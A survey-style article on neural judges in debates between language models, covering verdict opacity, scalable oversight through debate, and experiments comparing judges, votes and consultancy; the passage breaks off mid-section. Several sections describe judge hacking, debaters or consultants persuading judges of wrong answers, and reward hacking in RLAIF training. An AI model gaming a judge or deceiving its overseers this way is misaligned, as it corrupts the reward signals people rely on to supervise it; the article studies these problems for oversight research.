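# Neural judges in debates between AI models, and how their verdicts can be checked

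## What happens in a debate between AI models, and when is its verdict opaque?

In multi-agent debate, two or more language models exchange arguments about a question before an answer is chosen. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to write what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. In many debate systems, another language model, called the neural judge, reads the exchange and decides the outcome. Its verdict may be a winner, a label, a score or a ranking. It is hard to find out whether a verdict is right and how the judge reached it, because the judge computes it from billions of learned numbers and nobody can read that calculation as a line of argument.

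Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of debate between AI models. Some definitions require the models to agree on an answer, some let them keep disagreeing, and some include a judge.

### A small debate, from question to verdict

*VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025), which describes a software library for building automated judges, sets out the usual course of a judged debate. The debaters receive a question, and each gives an answer with arguments. They respond to each other for a fixed number of rounds, often three to five. The judge then reads the whole transcript and picks the debater who argued more convincingly.

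In an invented example, two language models debate for two rounds about whether a customer returned a kettle in time. The customer ordered it from an online shop on 3 March, received it on 6 March and sent it back on 4 April. The shop accepts returns within 30 days. A program gives both models the question, the order file and the shop's terms, and tells Debater A to argue that the return was in time and Debater B to argue that it wasn't. The judge sees only what the debaters write, not the order file or the terms.

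In the first round, A writes that the buyer returned the kettle 29 days after delivery, within the 30-day limit. B, which cannot yet see A's text, writes that 32 days passed between the order and the return. Each then reads the other's opening. A quotes a clause that starts the 30 days on the day of delivery. B replies that the shop confirmed the sale by email on 3 March and that a buyer should count from the confirmation. The program joins the four texts into a transcript and passes it to the judge. The judge names A the winner and adds a paragraph explaining that the quoted clause ties the period to delivery and that B cited no clause for counting from the email.

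Real instructions to judges call for much the same thing. In *When Debate Helps*, a 2026 study of models that answer, compare and vote, a judge decides when the vote is tied. It is told to write a short note on the decisive evidence, then give the answer on the last line. A language model bases each piece of text on the text so far, so the note can influence the answer, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will.

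A judge could write the same paragraph as the kettle judge even if it sided with A because A spoke first or wrote more. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that model judges are known to have both biases, and also to prefer text they wrote themselves. A verdict is opaque when an outsider can neither inspect nor recompute how the judge reached it from the debate. Running the judge again on the same transcript does not help much, because it only repeats the calculation. The judge may name the same winner, but the reader still does not know which argument decided the verdict.

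### Better answers, or better supervision

Many researchers run debates simply to get better answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own over several rounds. The copies almost always converged on a single, more accurate answer. No judge is needed when the models agree, and a vote can settle a disagreement. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), the group's answer is the one that most models give in the last round. Anyone can recount the votes, although how each model arrived at its vote is as hidden as any judge's reasoning.

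Motger and colleagues extracted 151 debate designs from 141 studies. The debating models decide as a group in 52.3% of the designs, and a judge decides in 39.1%. Another 4.0% combine the two, usually by calling in a judge when the group fails to agree. Designers tend to leave mathematics and logic to the group and to use judges for tasks such as assessing texts or medical diagnosis. Judges are therefore common in the tasks that have no answer key to check their verdicts against.

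The other reason to hold a debate is supervision. Developers steer their models largely by human feedback. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues warn that this may stop working once AI systems match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks, because people could no longer judge efficiently what the systems do. A second, equally capable system might point out the flaws in what the first one does. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Christiano had been looking for ways to break hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly, and Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate "became a variant of that scheme".

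In the 2018 game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum. It depends on the premise that, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent that lies will usually face an opponent that can expose it, so training the agents to win will push them towards honesty. Irving and colleagues stress that the premise is empirical. It could hold for only some questions.

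Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of attack and reply down to a statement the judge can assess, so the judge never has to weigh all the merits of both places. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They also warn that people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe, and that an agent may rest its case on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

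Language models of 2018 could not yet hold such a debate, so the experiment with machines used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and each claimed a digit, one honestly and one falsely. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. Given six pixels picked at random, the classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters picked the pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. A further limitation is that neither program could falsify a pixel, whereas a debater using words can misquote. The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits (it was easy to pass off a 4 as a 9), so even this small judge had weaknesses that an opponent could exploit.

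### Consultancy, and the verdict as a reward

To find out whether the opponent contributes anything, researchers need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose. One expert argues for one answer, the judge may ask questions, and nobody replies for the other side. In the kettle case, the judge might hear only Debater B's argument about the 32 days, and would have to think to ask when the period begins.

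Michael and colleagues made their consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. The design also makes consultancy rather easy to beat, since a real assistant is not wrong half of the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They compared debate with the judge answering alone, and also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own side. Their judges believed an open consultant about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When a second model argued against the chosen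 answer, the judges were much better at spotting wrong answers, but they also came to doubt some right ones.

A gullible judge is a serious problem because the proposal is to train models on its verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training makes outputs like the high-reward ones more likely. An answer key can supply the reward for school mathematics, but there is no key for a summary of a long document or a piece of open-ended research, so a debate verdict can be used instead. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short and suggested that a program trained to predict human verdicts could judge most of the debates. After training, the model can answer questions without debating.

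*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of debate with a neural judge. A Google DeepMind model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the same model in a second role criticises the solution, and a weaker model judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These rewards depend on how often the judge sided with each role, not on why. Training therefore strengthens whatever persuaded the judge, whether that was sound reasoning or bold type and confident phrasing. Winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. Elasky and colleagues observe that endorsing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because the first error rewards flawed reasoning while the second only withholds a reward.

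### Correct, consistent, faithfully explained, checkable

A verdict can be good in at least four ways, which discussions of neural judges often conflate. It is correct if it names the right answer. It is consistent if the judge reaches it again on rereading the debate, or on reading it with the speakers in the other order. Its explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the verdict, rather than a reason that merely could have. The verdict is checkable if someone other than the judge can test all of it, or a stated part, by recomputing it or comparing it with evidence. Any of the four can hold while the other three fail, as further invented versions of the kettle case show.

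A verdict can be correct without being consistent, accurately explained or checkable. Suppose the judge favours whoever speaks first, and A speaks first. The judge correctly names A but cites the delivery clause, which played no part in its decision. It would have named B if B had spoken first. If the shop has also lost its terms and the delivery slip, nobody can look up whether the verdict is right.

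Something milder than this probably happens often. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after they read a debate. When the researchers had not planted a belief in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was right 84.85% of the time before reading and 90.40% after, so more than four in five of its correct verdicts were answers it had already given. A paragraph crediting such a verdict to one debater's argument could easily be wrong about where the verdict came from.

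If the judge prefers longer text and B writes more, B wins on every run and in either order. The verdict comes with a paragraph about confirmation emails and is consistent but wrong. Averaging repeated votes, as in the DeepMind training, evens out chance variation between runs, such as a six-to-two split on the same transcript, but it cannot remove a bias that all the votes share.

An explanation can be faithful and have no other merit. Suppose a judge program finds no decisive argument, draws a random number to choose B, and reports that it did so. The report is true, but the verdict is wrong and another draw might reverse it. If the papers are lost and the number has been discarded, there is also nothing to test the verdict against.

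Finally, suppose the shop has its papers back, but the judge is wrong, inconsistent and dishonest about its reasons. Anyone can now read the clause, count 29 days and overturn the verdict. A verdict is checkable if a test for it exists, even if the verdict fails that test.

A verdict can therefore be opaque and checkable at the same time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make the equivalent point about a single model's claims. In their example, an organiser checks a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by picking one of the schedule's requirements at random and comparing it with the records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks at least one, a single check has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding a violation, and further random checks raise that chance. The organiser doesn't need to know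 how the model built the schedule. However, the method requires fixed records and a known chance of catching a false claim no matter how the model answers, and many questions that people might put to a debate offer neither.

In mathematics, a reader can often check an answer without relying on the judge's reasoning. In one transcript that Kenton and colleagues printed from the 2026 training runs, the problem asks for every x that makes three logarithmic expressions a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The solver answers 64 and 1/4, and the critic alleges a mishandled special case. The judge deliberates at length, repeating the same steps several times, and sides with the solver. A reader can check the first answer by substituting 64 for x, which gives the terms 6, 4 and 8/3, each two-thirds of the one before. This confirms one of the two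 values, but it doesn't show that there are no others or whether the judge's deliberation describes what produced its vote.

### Drawing the arguments

An argument graph tries to show how a debate leads to its verdict, using a diagram whose points are arguments and whose arrows show which argument attacks or supports which. The kettle debate needs three points. The first argument is that the return was in time, because it came 29 days after delivery. The second is that the return was late, because 32 days had passed since the order, and it attacks the first. The third is that the shop's terms start the period on delivery, which attacks the second argument and supports the first. A reader who knows nothing about the judge can see why A should win and what would change the result. If the clause turns out to come from an outdated version of the terms, the third argument is removed and B's objection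 stands again. A verdict is contestable if it responds in this predictable way when a person corrects one of the arguments or scores behind it, and a fixed formula applied to the graph can produce such a verdict. By contrast, striking out a sentence in a neural judge's written reasons doesn't change its verdict. However, a person or another language model must first identify the arguments in the transcript and decide which of them really attack each other, and a mistake at that stage carries through to the verdict however exact the formula is.

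## How do existing systems turn a debate into a verdict?

Most existing systems derive a verdict directly from the text of a debate, without building a graph. In some, one judge reads the whole debate. Others use a panel of judges, have the judge fill in a score sheet, or count the debaters' own answers. These designs differ greatly in how much they give an outsider to check.

### One judge reads the whole transcript

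*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced a design with two debaters and a judge that many later papers cite. The design is meant to help with self-review, where a model that has settled on an answer rarely comes up with new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. One model takes the affirmative side, another is told to disagree, and a third judges.

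The debaters speak in a fixed order, and each reads everything written so far. At the end of every round, the judge reads the history and decides whether the debate has produced the correct solution. If it decides yes, the debate stops. If it has not decided yes by the round limit, it extracts a final answer from the whole history. The judge therefore controls the debate's length as well as its outcome, and it may stop the debate just before one side would have exposed a mistake.

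One test question asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. Dividing the circumferences gives 3, which is wrong because the trip around the larger circle adds one more turn. The negative side pointed this out, and the judge gave the answer 4, writing that the negative side had considered both rotations. An outsider can read the transcript, the judge's decision after each round and this short justification, and can test the answer with two cardboard discs. The other half of the experiments, on translation, had no such test. A single model translated a Chinese sentence literally as "Eat up an enemy division", and the debate produced "Eliminate an enemy division". Only someone who knows both languages can tell that the second is better.

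On 200 trick questions like the one about the circles, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 26.0% correctly alone and 37.0% with debate, while the larger GPT-4 reached 51.0% alone. Liang and colleagues also found that a judge tends to prefer the side that runs on the same model as the judge.

In the Verdict library, Kalra and Tang build a judged debate from small blocks of code. One block joins the debaters' messages into a single string, which the judging block then reads. The library restricts the judge's output to a scale that the developer sets in advance, such as a choice between two debaters or a number from 1 to 5. The fixed scale makes the verdict easy for the next program to use, but it doesn't show how the judge reached it.

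The library can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. If a judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the program can record 4.4 instead of 4. An outsider can then see how close the judge was to a different score, but not what would have changed its choice. Kalra and Tang tested a related design on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better. Four blocks argued for and against each answer before the judge chose. All of them ran on GPT-4o, and the system scored 63.55%, compared with 56.57% for GPT-4o judging without the arguments.

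### Panels of judges

MADISSE, the system presented in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), uses adjudicators only when its debaters can't agree. It checks whether a summary contains only what its source document supports. Four debaters start from assigned positions, two arguing that it does and two that it doesn't. They argue for up to three rounds and may change sides. If all four agree at the end of a round, their label is the verdict. If they still disagree after the last round, several adjudicators read the debaters' final arguments, each in a different random order, and each outputs a label with an explanation. The majority label becomes the verdict.

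Shuffling the arguments guards against a preference for whichever comes first, since different orders would push adjudicators in different directions. However, the adjudicators receive only the final arguments, so they may never see a good point that a debater made early and then dropped. The system also publishes only one explanation, picked at random from the majority's. An outsider with the full log can recount the labels, but a reader can't tell from the published explanation whether adjudicators might have chosen the same label for incompatible reasons.

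Koupaee and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on sound and unsound summaries. On meeting summaries, it rose from 68.2% for a single Llama 3 model to 75.1% for MADISSE. Without assigned positions, the debate reached only 69.1%, so most of the gain came from making some debaters look for errors. This also led to more false alarms. Of the 770 sentences that linguists examined for the team, 131 were ambiguous, meaning a careful reader could call them supported or unsupported depending on the interpretation.

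*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) uses advocates, a judge and a jury to decide which of two answers to a question is better. In the quick protocol, MORE, three advocates per answer write defences in parallel. The system merges these into one defence for each side, and the judge scores both sides once. In the slower protocol, SAMRE, one advocate per answer argues over several rounds. After each round, the judge scores both sides and gives feedback, which the advocates use in the next round. The debate stops when the gap between the scores has settled or its budget of rounds or text runs out.

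A jury, rather than the judge's scores, normally decides the case. The jurors, usually five, read the full transcript without seeing who wrote each argument. They all run on the same model, but each has instructions to read as a particular person, such as a retired professor of ethics or a technology entrepreneur. Each juror scores both answers and writes a reason, and the answer favored by the majority wins.

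If the jury ties, the judge's scores decide the verdict, but the description of D3 is inconsistent about which score to use. The main text uses the judge's cumulative score, while the step-by-step algorithm for SAMRE uses the final score. Suppose the judge gives side A scores of 8, 7 and 6 over three rounds, and side B scores of 5, 6 and 7. A wins 21 to 18 on the cumulative score, but B wins 7 to 6 on the final score. To recompute the verdict after a tie, an outsider would first need to find out which rule the program used.

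D3 records every argument, the judge's scores and feedback, and each juror's scores and reason, which is a much fuller record than a single judge leaves. Harrasse and colleagues call the process transparent and auditable, and report that 94% of 500 juror reasons referred explicitly to the transcript. This figure doesn't show that the reasons are faithful, because a juror can refer to an argument that had no effect on its vote. The jurors also read the judge's scores before they vote, so their five votes may partly repeat the judge's opinion.

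On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, a single judge agreed with human raters 72.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for MORE and 86.3% for SAMRE. Five jurors without the invented personalities reached 81.3%, so most of the improvement came from having more votes. Longer debates made little difference to the verdicts. Under SAMRE, 58% of debates stopped by the second round, and forcing debates to continue after the scores had settled changed only 6% of the verdicts.

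In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), each judge gives a verdict, reads the others' responses and answers again. This repeats until all the judges agree or they reach a fixed number of rounds, in which case the majority decides. Hu and colleagues prove that this beats a majority vote on the judges' first answers, but only under several assumptions. One is that the judges respond independently once they share an interpretation of the task, an assumption that fails if they copy one another.

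In the experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on LLMBar from 77.75% under majority voting to 81.83%, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 81.80% to 74.00%. To save computing time, Hu and colleagues stop the discussion once the distribution of the judges' accuracy has barely changed for two rounds. As they describe it, the rule counts correct decisions, so it needs questions with known answers, which new disputes don't have.

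### Scores on a list of criteria

In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026), a judge scores the arguments if the debaters disagree after the first round. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, rates each debater's argument from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, for a maximum of 40 points. The system averages the totals of all debaters who propose the same answer, and the answer with the highest average leads. The debaters then revise their arguments and the judge scores them again. If the same answer leads both times, it wins. If the leaders differ or the scores tie, the majority of the debaters decides.

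Imagine that three debaters argue about the kettle, two of them for "in time" and one for "late". In the first round the judge might fill in the sheet like this:

| Criterion | Debater 1 (in time) | Debater 2 (in time) | Debater 3 (late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Logical structure | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence quality | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Clarity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Premise relevance | 4 | 3 | 3 |
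| Premise sufficiency | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Counterargument handling | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Specificity | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 21 | 26 |

In the first round, "in time" averages 24.5 and "late" has 26, so "late" leads, even though Debater 1 has the highest score. Without Debater 2, whose poor arguments lower the average, "in time" would lead by 28 to 26. In the second round, Debater 1 quotes the delivery clause and gets 34, Debater 2 repeats the quotation and gets 30, and Debater 3 drops to 25, so "in time" leads by 32 to 25. Because the two rounds have different leaders, the judge's 48 separate scores don't settle the case. The system falls back on the majority, and "in time" wins by two votes to one.

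Anyone can redo this arithmetic, but not the step from the text to the scores. For evidence quality, the instructions define a 3 as "Some examples but generic" and a 2 as "Vague references". A reader could defend either for Debater 3. Taking one point from Debater 3 on each of two criteria would have put "in time" ahead in the first round, by 24.5 to 24. The judge's output form has space only for the scores and each debater's answer, not for reasons. The printed prompt has a slot for the debaters' statements but none for the question or any source documents. For factual grounding, the judge must therefore rely on its own knowledge or on how factual an argument sounds.

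*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) scores arguments on questions that have no answer key, such as whether free will exists. A domain is defeasible if better reasoning could in principle overturn any position in it. Each debater keeps a structured list of claims, evidence and assumptions, and gives each item a strength between 0 and 1. The other debaters challenge particular items, and the list's owner replies. A separate model, the adjudicator, sees the challenge and the reply but not the philosophical outlook assigned to either debater.

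One system scores each side from 0 to 1 for logic and again for ethics, by standards that the user selects. Each side's combined score is a weighted average of the two. The challenge succeeds if the challenger leads by at least a set threshold, and the reply succeeds if the defender leads by that much. Otherwise, the result is unresolved.

The weights given to logic and ethics can change the verdict even when the scores stay the same. Suppose a challenge gets 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, the reply gets 0.6 and 0.7, and either side needs a lead of 0.1 to win. With equal weights, the combined scores are 0.60 and 0.65, so the dispute is unresolved. If only logic counts, the challenge succeeds by 0.8 to 0.6, and if only ethics counts, the reply succeeds by 0.7 to 0.4. Giovannelli and Kent saw a similar reversal in debates about free will between an empiricist and a supernaturalist, with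 ten debates for each setting. The empiricist did better when only logic counted and when both counted, while the supernaturalist did better when only ethics counted. Outsiders can see the weights and dispute them, but Giovannelli and Kent concede that setting a weight to zero doesn't remove the model's own values from its judgments.

These debates end with revised beliefs instead of a single winner. After a successful challenge, the defender must weaken its position, and a formula recalculates the strength of its overall thesis. By default, this is the average strength of its claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims. Three claims averaging 0.8 give 0.6, while five averaging 0.75 give 0.625, so a debater can gain by adding slightly weaker claims. Here too the calculation is open to inspection, but it starts from numbers that language models supplied without any fixed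 method.

### Counting answers without a judge

A system can also settle a debate by a rule instead of a judge. Bilgin and colleagues had each debater state an answer and its confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, in every round, and tried four rules on the results. Under one, early majority, the debate stops after the first round in which more than half of the debaters agree. Under unanimity, the debate continues until all of them agree, and if they still disagree after five rounds, the early majority rule applies. The confidence rule runs all five rounds and picks the answer with the highest average confidence. Read literally, this means an answer given by one debater who is certain would beat an answer shared by four who are fairly sure.

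The fourth rule uses entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If pᵢ is the share of debaters behind answer i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when all debaters agree and highest when all options have equal support. The debate stops when H falls below H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n)), where H_max is the highest possible entropy and n is now the number of debaters. Bilgin and colleagues chose 0.14 because it gave the best accuracy on a separate set of 100 questions.

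With four options, H_max is 2. For three debaters, the threshold is about 0.69. A 2–1 split has an entropy of 0.92, so the debate continues until all three agree or time runs out. For seven debaters, the threshold is about 1.25. A 4–3 split has an entropy of 0.99 and ends the debate, but a 4–2–1 split has an entropy of 1.38 and doesn't. The leading answer has four supporters in both cases, but the rule is stricter when the other votes are divided among more answers, even if the leader is further ahead.

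*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) covers other kinds of vote. In approval voting, each debater lists every answer it would accept. In cumulative voting, each debater distributes up to 25 points among the answers. Suppose two debaters in the kettle case give 13 points to "in time" and 12 to "late", and the third gives all 25 to "late". "Late" wins by 49 to 26, although two of the three prefer "in time". A recount is therefore meaningful only if the designer fixed the voting rule before the debate.

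An outsider can recount the votes under any of these rules, except where the system breaks a tie at random, but the arguments are not part of the count. Two votes for "in time" count the same whether both debaters read the delivery clause, one read it and the other copied, or both miscounted the days. *L-MAD* (2026), which compares debate structures for legal reasoning, found that copying is a problem for small models. Models with about 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) did much better when they voted than when they had to reach a consensus. Under pressure to agree, they often adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning even if it was flawed. Models with 30 billion or more parameters generally did better with consensus.

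### Does the judge beat the count?

Bilgin and colleagues compared their judge with the counting rules on 100 questions from each of four collections. MMLU has multiple-choice questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of everyday reasoning, and CUAD has yes-or-no questions about contracts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with five debaters, averaged over five runs. Each cell lists the scores for one model alone, early majority and the judge, in that order.

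| Debaters | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 55.0 / 60.0 / 68.4 | 39.0 / 40.2 / 44.0 | 59.2 / 66.8 / 67.2 | 64.8 / 65.2 / 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4 / 72.8 / 73.2 | 40.4 / 47.2 / 48.8 | 67.0 / 67.0 / 65.2 | 68.8 / 64.6 / 65.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 / 76.2 / 77.4 | 51.4 / 53.4 / 55.2 | 71.6 / 70.2 / 70.0 | 72.8 / 69.4 / 69.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.8 / 90.8 / 91.0 | 82.8 / 83.2 / 84.0 | 77.0 / 77.2 / 77.0 | 83.4 / 79.8 / 79.8 |

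The judge helped most on multiple-choice questions with weak debaters. It beat early majority by 8.4 points with Phi-4-mini debaters on MMLU, but by only 0.2 points with GPT-5-mini debaters. On contracts, three of the four models did better alone than in a debate of five, whichever method produced the verdict. Qwen also did best alone on StrategyQA. The other counting rules sometimes matched the judge or came close. Five Qwen debaters scored 77.4% on MMLU under unanimity, the same as with the judge, and with seven debaters on MMLU-Pro, the entropy rule came within half a point of the judge for Phi, Llama and Qwen.

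The judge was GPT-5-mini, which is much stronger than the other three models. On its own it answered 90.8% of the MMLU questions correctly, whereas the Phi debaters reached 68.4% with its help. Asking the judge the question directly would therefore work better than having it judge the debate. Its success with weak debaters may come from recognising the right answer instead of weighing the arguments, and the experiment can't separate the two. The figures also don't measure the judge's decisions alone, because the system skips the judge when the debaters agree at once and follows the majority when the two rounds of scoring conflict.

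In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on the cases where the debaters disagreed. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and then debated for two rounds. In 686 cases the debate ended two against one, and the lone debater was right in 175 of these, or about one in four. Majority voting was right on 74.3% of all the questions, and a judge that sided with the minority exactly when it was right would have raised this to 84.3%. GPT-4o read the complete logs and overturned the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

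He and colleagues conclude that the judge shares the debaters' blind spots. That may be part of the explanation, but 43% of the judge's reversals were right, well above the 25.5% expected from picking splits at random. It had some ability to spot a correct minority but overturned the majority too readily, since reversals help only if more than half of them are right. The judge, GPT-4o, also had no obvious advantage over all three debaters, one of which was Anthropic's newer Claude Haiku 4.5.

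A small program that isn't a language model did better. He and colleagues trained it on 22 features of each debate, such as how often debaters endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority held its position throughout. It made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, for a gain of 1.71 points. In the other 136 cases where the minority was right, it let the majority's answer stand. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the team adjusted how readily the program overruled the majority separately for each benchmark, using the same questions it was scored on. With one setting for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points. Eight of the features came from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments, but the program still gained 1.43 points without them.

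Anyone with the trained program and the 22 values can reproduce its decision. However, most of the values describe how the debaters behaved. In the kettle case, the program could take account of who changed sides and who endorsed whom, but it would not compare the quoted clause with the shop's terms.

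## How often is the judge right, and what happens when models are trained on its verdicts?

Debate has worked best in experiments where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In the usual design, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge answers a question about it using only their arguments and quotations. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debates between people helped such judges more than consultancy did. In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between strong language models could also help weaker judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains that year on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full.

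Elasky and colleagues take this history to mean that some of the early success came from giving the judge evidence rather than helping it check an argument. The difference matters for supervision because a person overseeing a capable model can often see all of its work, such as a program or a proof, and still not know whether it is right.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with no hidden information. One model, the solver, writes a program or completes a puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Because the critic may agree, neither side has to defend an answer it would reject. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model from the same company judges whether the solution is correct. For comparison, they also tested consultancy, in which the solver defends its solution alone. The tasks were 976 programming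 problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with grids. Stored tests and answers show whether each solution was right.

The measure is macro-F1, the plain average of the judge's F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For "correct", precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are true, and recall is the share of correct solutions that receive that verdict. A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), explains the choice with the example of a judge that accepts every solution when 60.8% of them are right. Its accuracy is 60.8%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378, the average of 0.756 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect".

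The table gives the difference between debate and consultancy in points, where one point is 0.01 of macro-F1.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

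Three pairings gained and two showed no effect distinguishable from zero. The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions it fell to 7.3 points, because the judge did better in consultancy. In the three pairings that gained, debate helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. Judges rejected right solutions about as often as before.

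Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. One is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone, since otherwise the criticism can't help the judge. In the two pairings where debate achieved nothing, the critic was at most 0.7 points better. In all five pairings, the debating model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage doesn't explain why debate failed in two of them.

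The second condition is that the judge must verify the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. To measure this, the team reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the successful pairings did so in at least 91% of the debate transcripts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of the consultancy transcripts, but in only 16% to 31% of transcripts with a critic. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less when there was a critic.

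Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis rather than an established law because they tested five pairings. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the two that failed, so the data can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The successful pairings were also the most capable, and general ability might explain all the results.

Their follow-up makes the judges look less independent. The judge in the strongest Qwen pairing had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably err on harder questions, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". This seems at odds with the high verification rates, but a judge can write out its own working and still follow the critic. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were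 within three points of the critics' own, so a developer could have used the critic's opinion as the verdict with little loss.

The critics in this experiment had no incentive to mislead, because they could give their actual assessments and were not rewarded for winning. One reader of the follow-up objected that this is a grader with extra structure, not adversarial debate. The objection is fair if the aim is to supervise models that might lie, because the experiment measures how well a weak judge uses an honest second opinion.

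The same reader suspected that macro-F1 overstated the benefit of debate, because it gives higher scores to judges that split their verdicts more evenly, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this could explain only about one point of the 14-point gain in the strongest Qwen pairing. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on programming and by nearly 11 points for both pairings on the puzzles.

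The follow-up also added competition mathematics, for a total of eight combinations of task and models, and reports a gain from debate in five. One of these gains is doubtful because, on mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 when it read the solution with no arguments. Debate avoided the harm of a one-sided defence, but didn't improve on the judge reading the solution alone. In the other four, the judge also scored higher after debate than with the solution alone, and the largest gap was 0.906 to 0.719, for the Gemini pairing.

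Further rounds of argument made almost no difference to the verdicts. In the three original successes, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For labelling answers, one independent critique seems to work about as well as a full debate and takes less computation.

### People, models and panels as judges

Carro and colleagues compared human and neural judges on questions about science and technology. For each question, the judge chooses between two statements. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, and the second is that it supported research into them and gave up after finding them unviable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defend one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judge chooses once before reading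 the debate and again afterwards.
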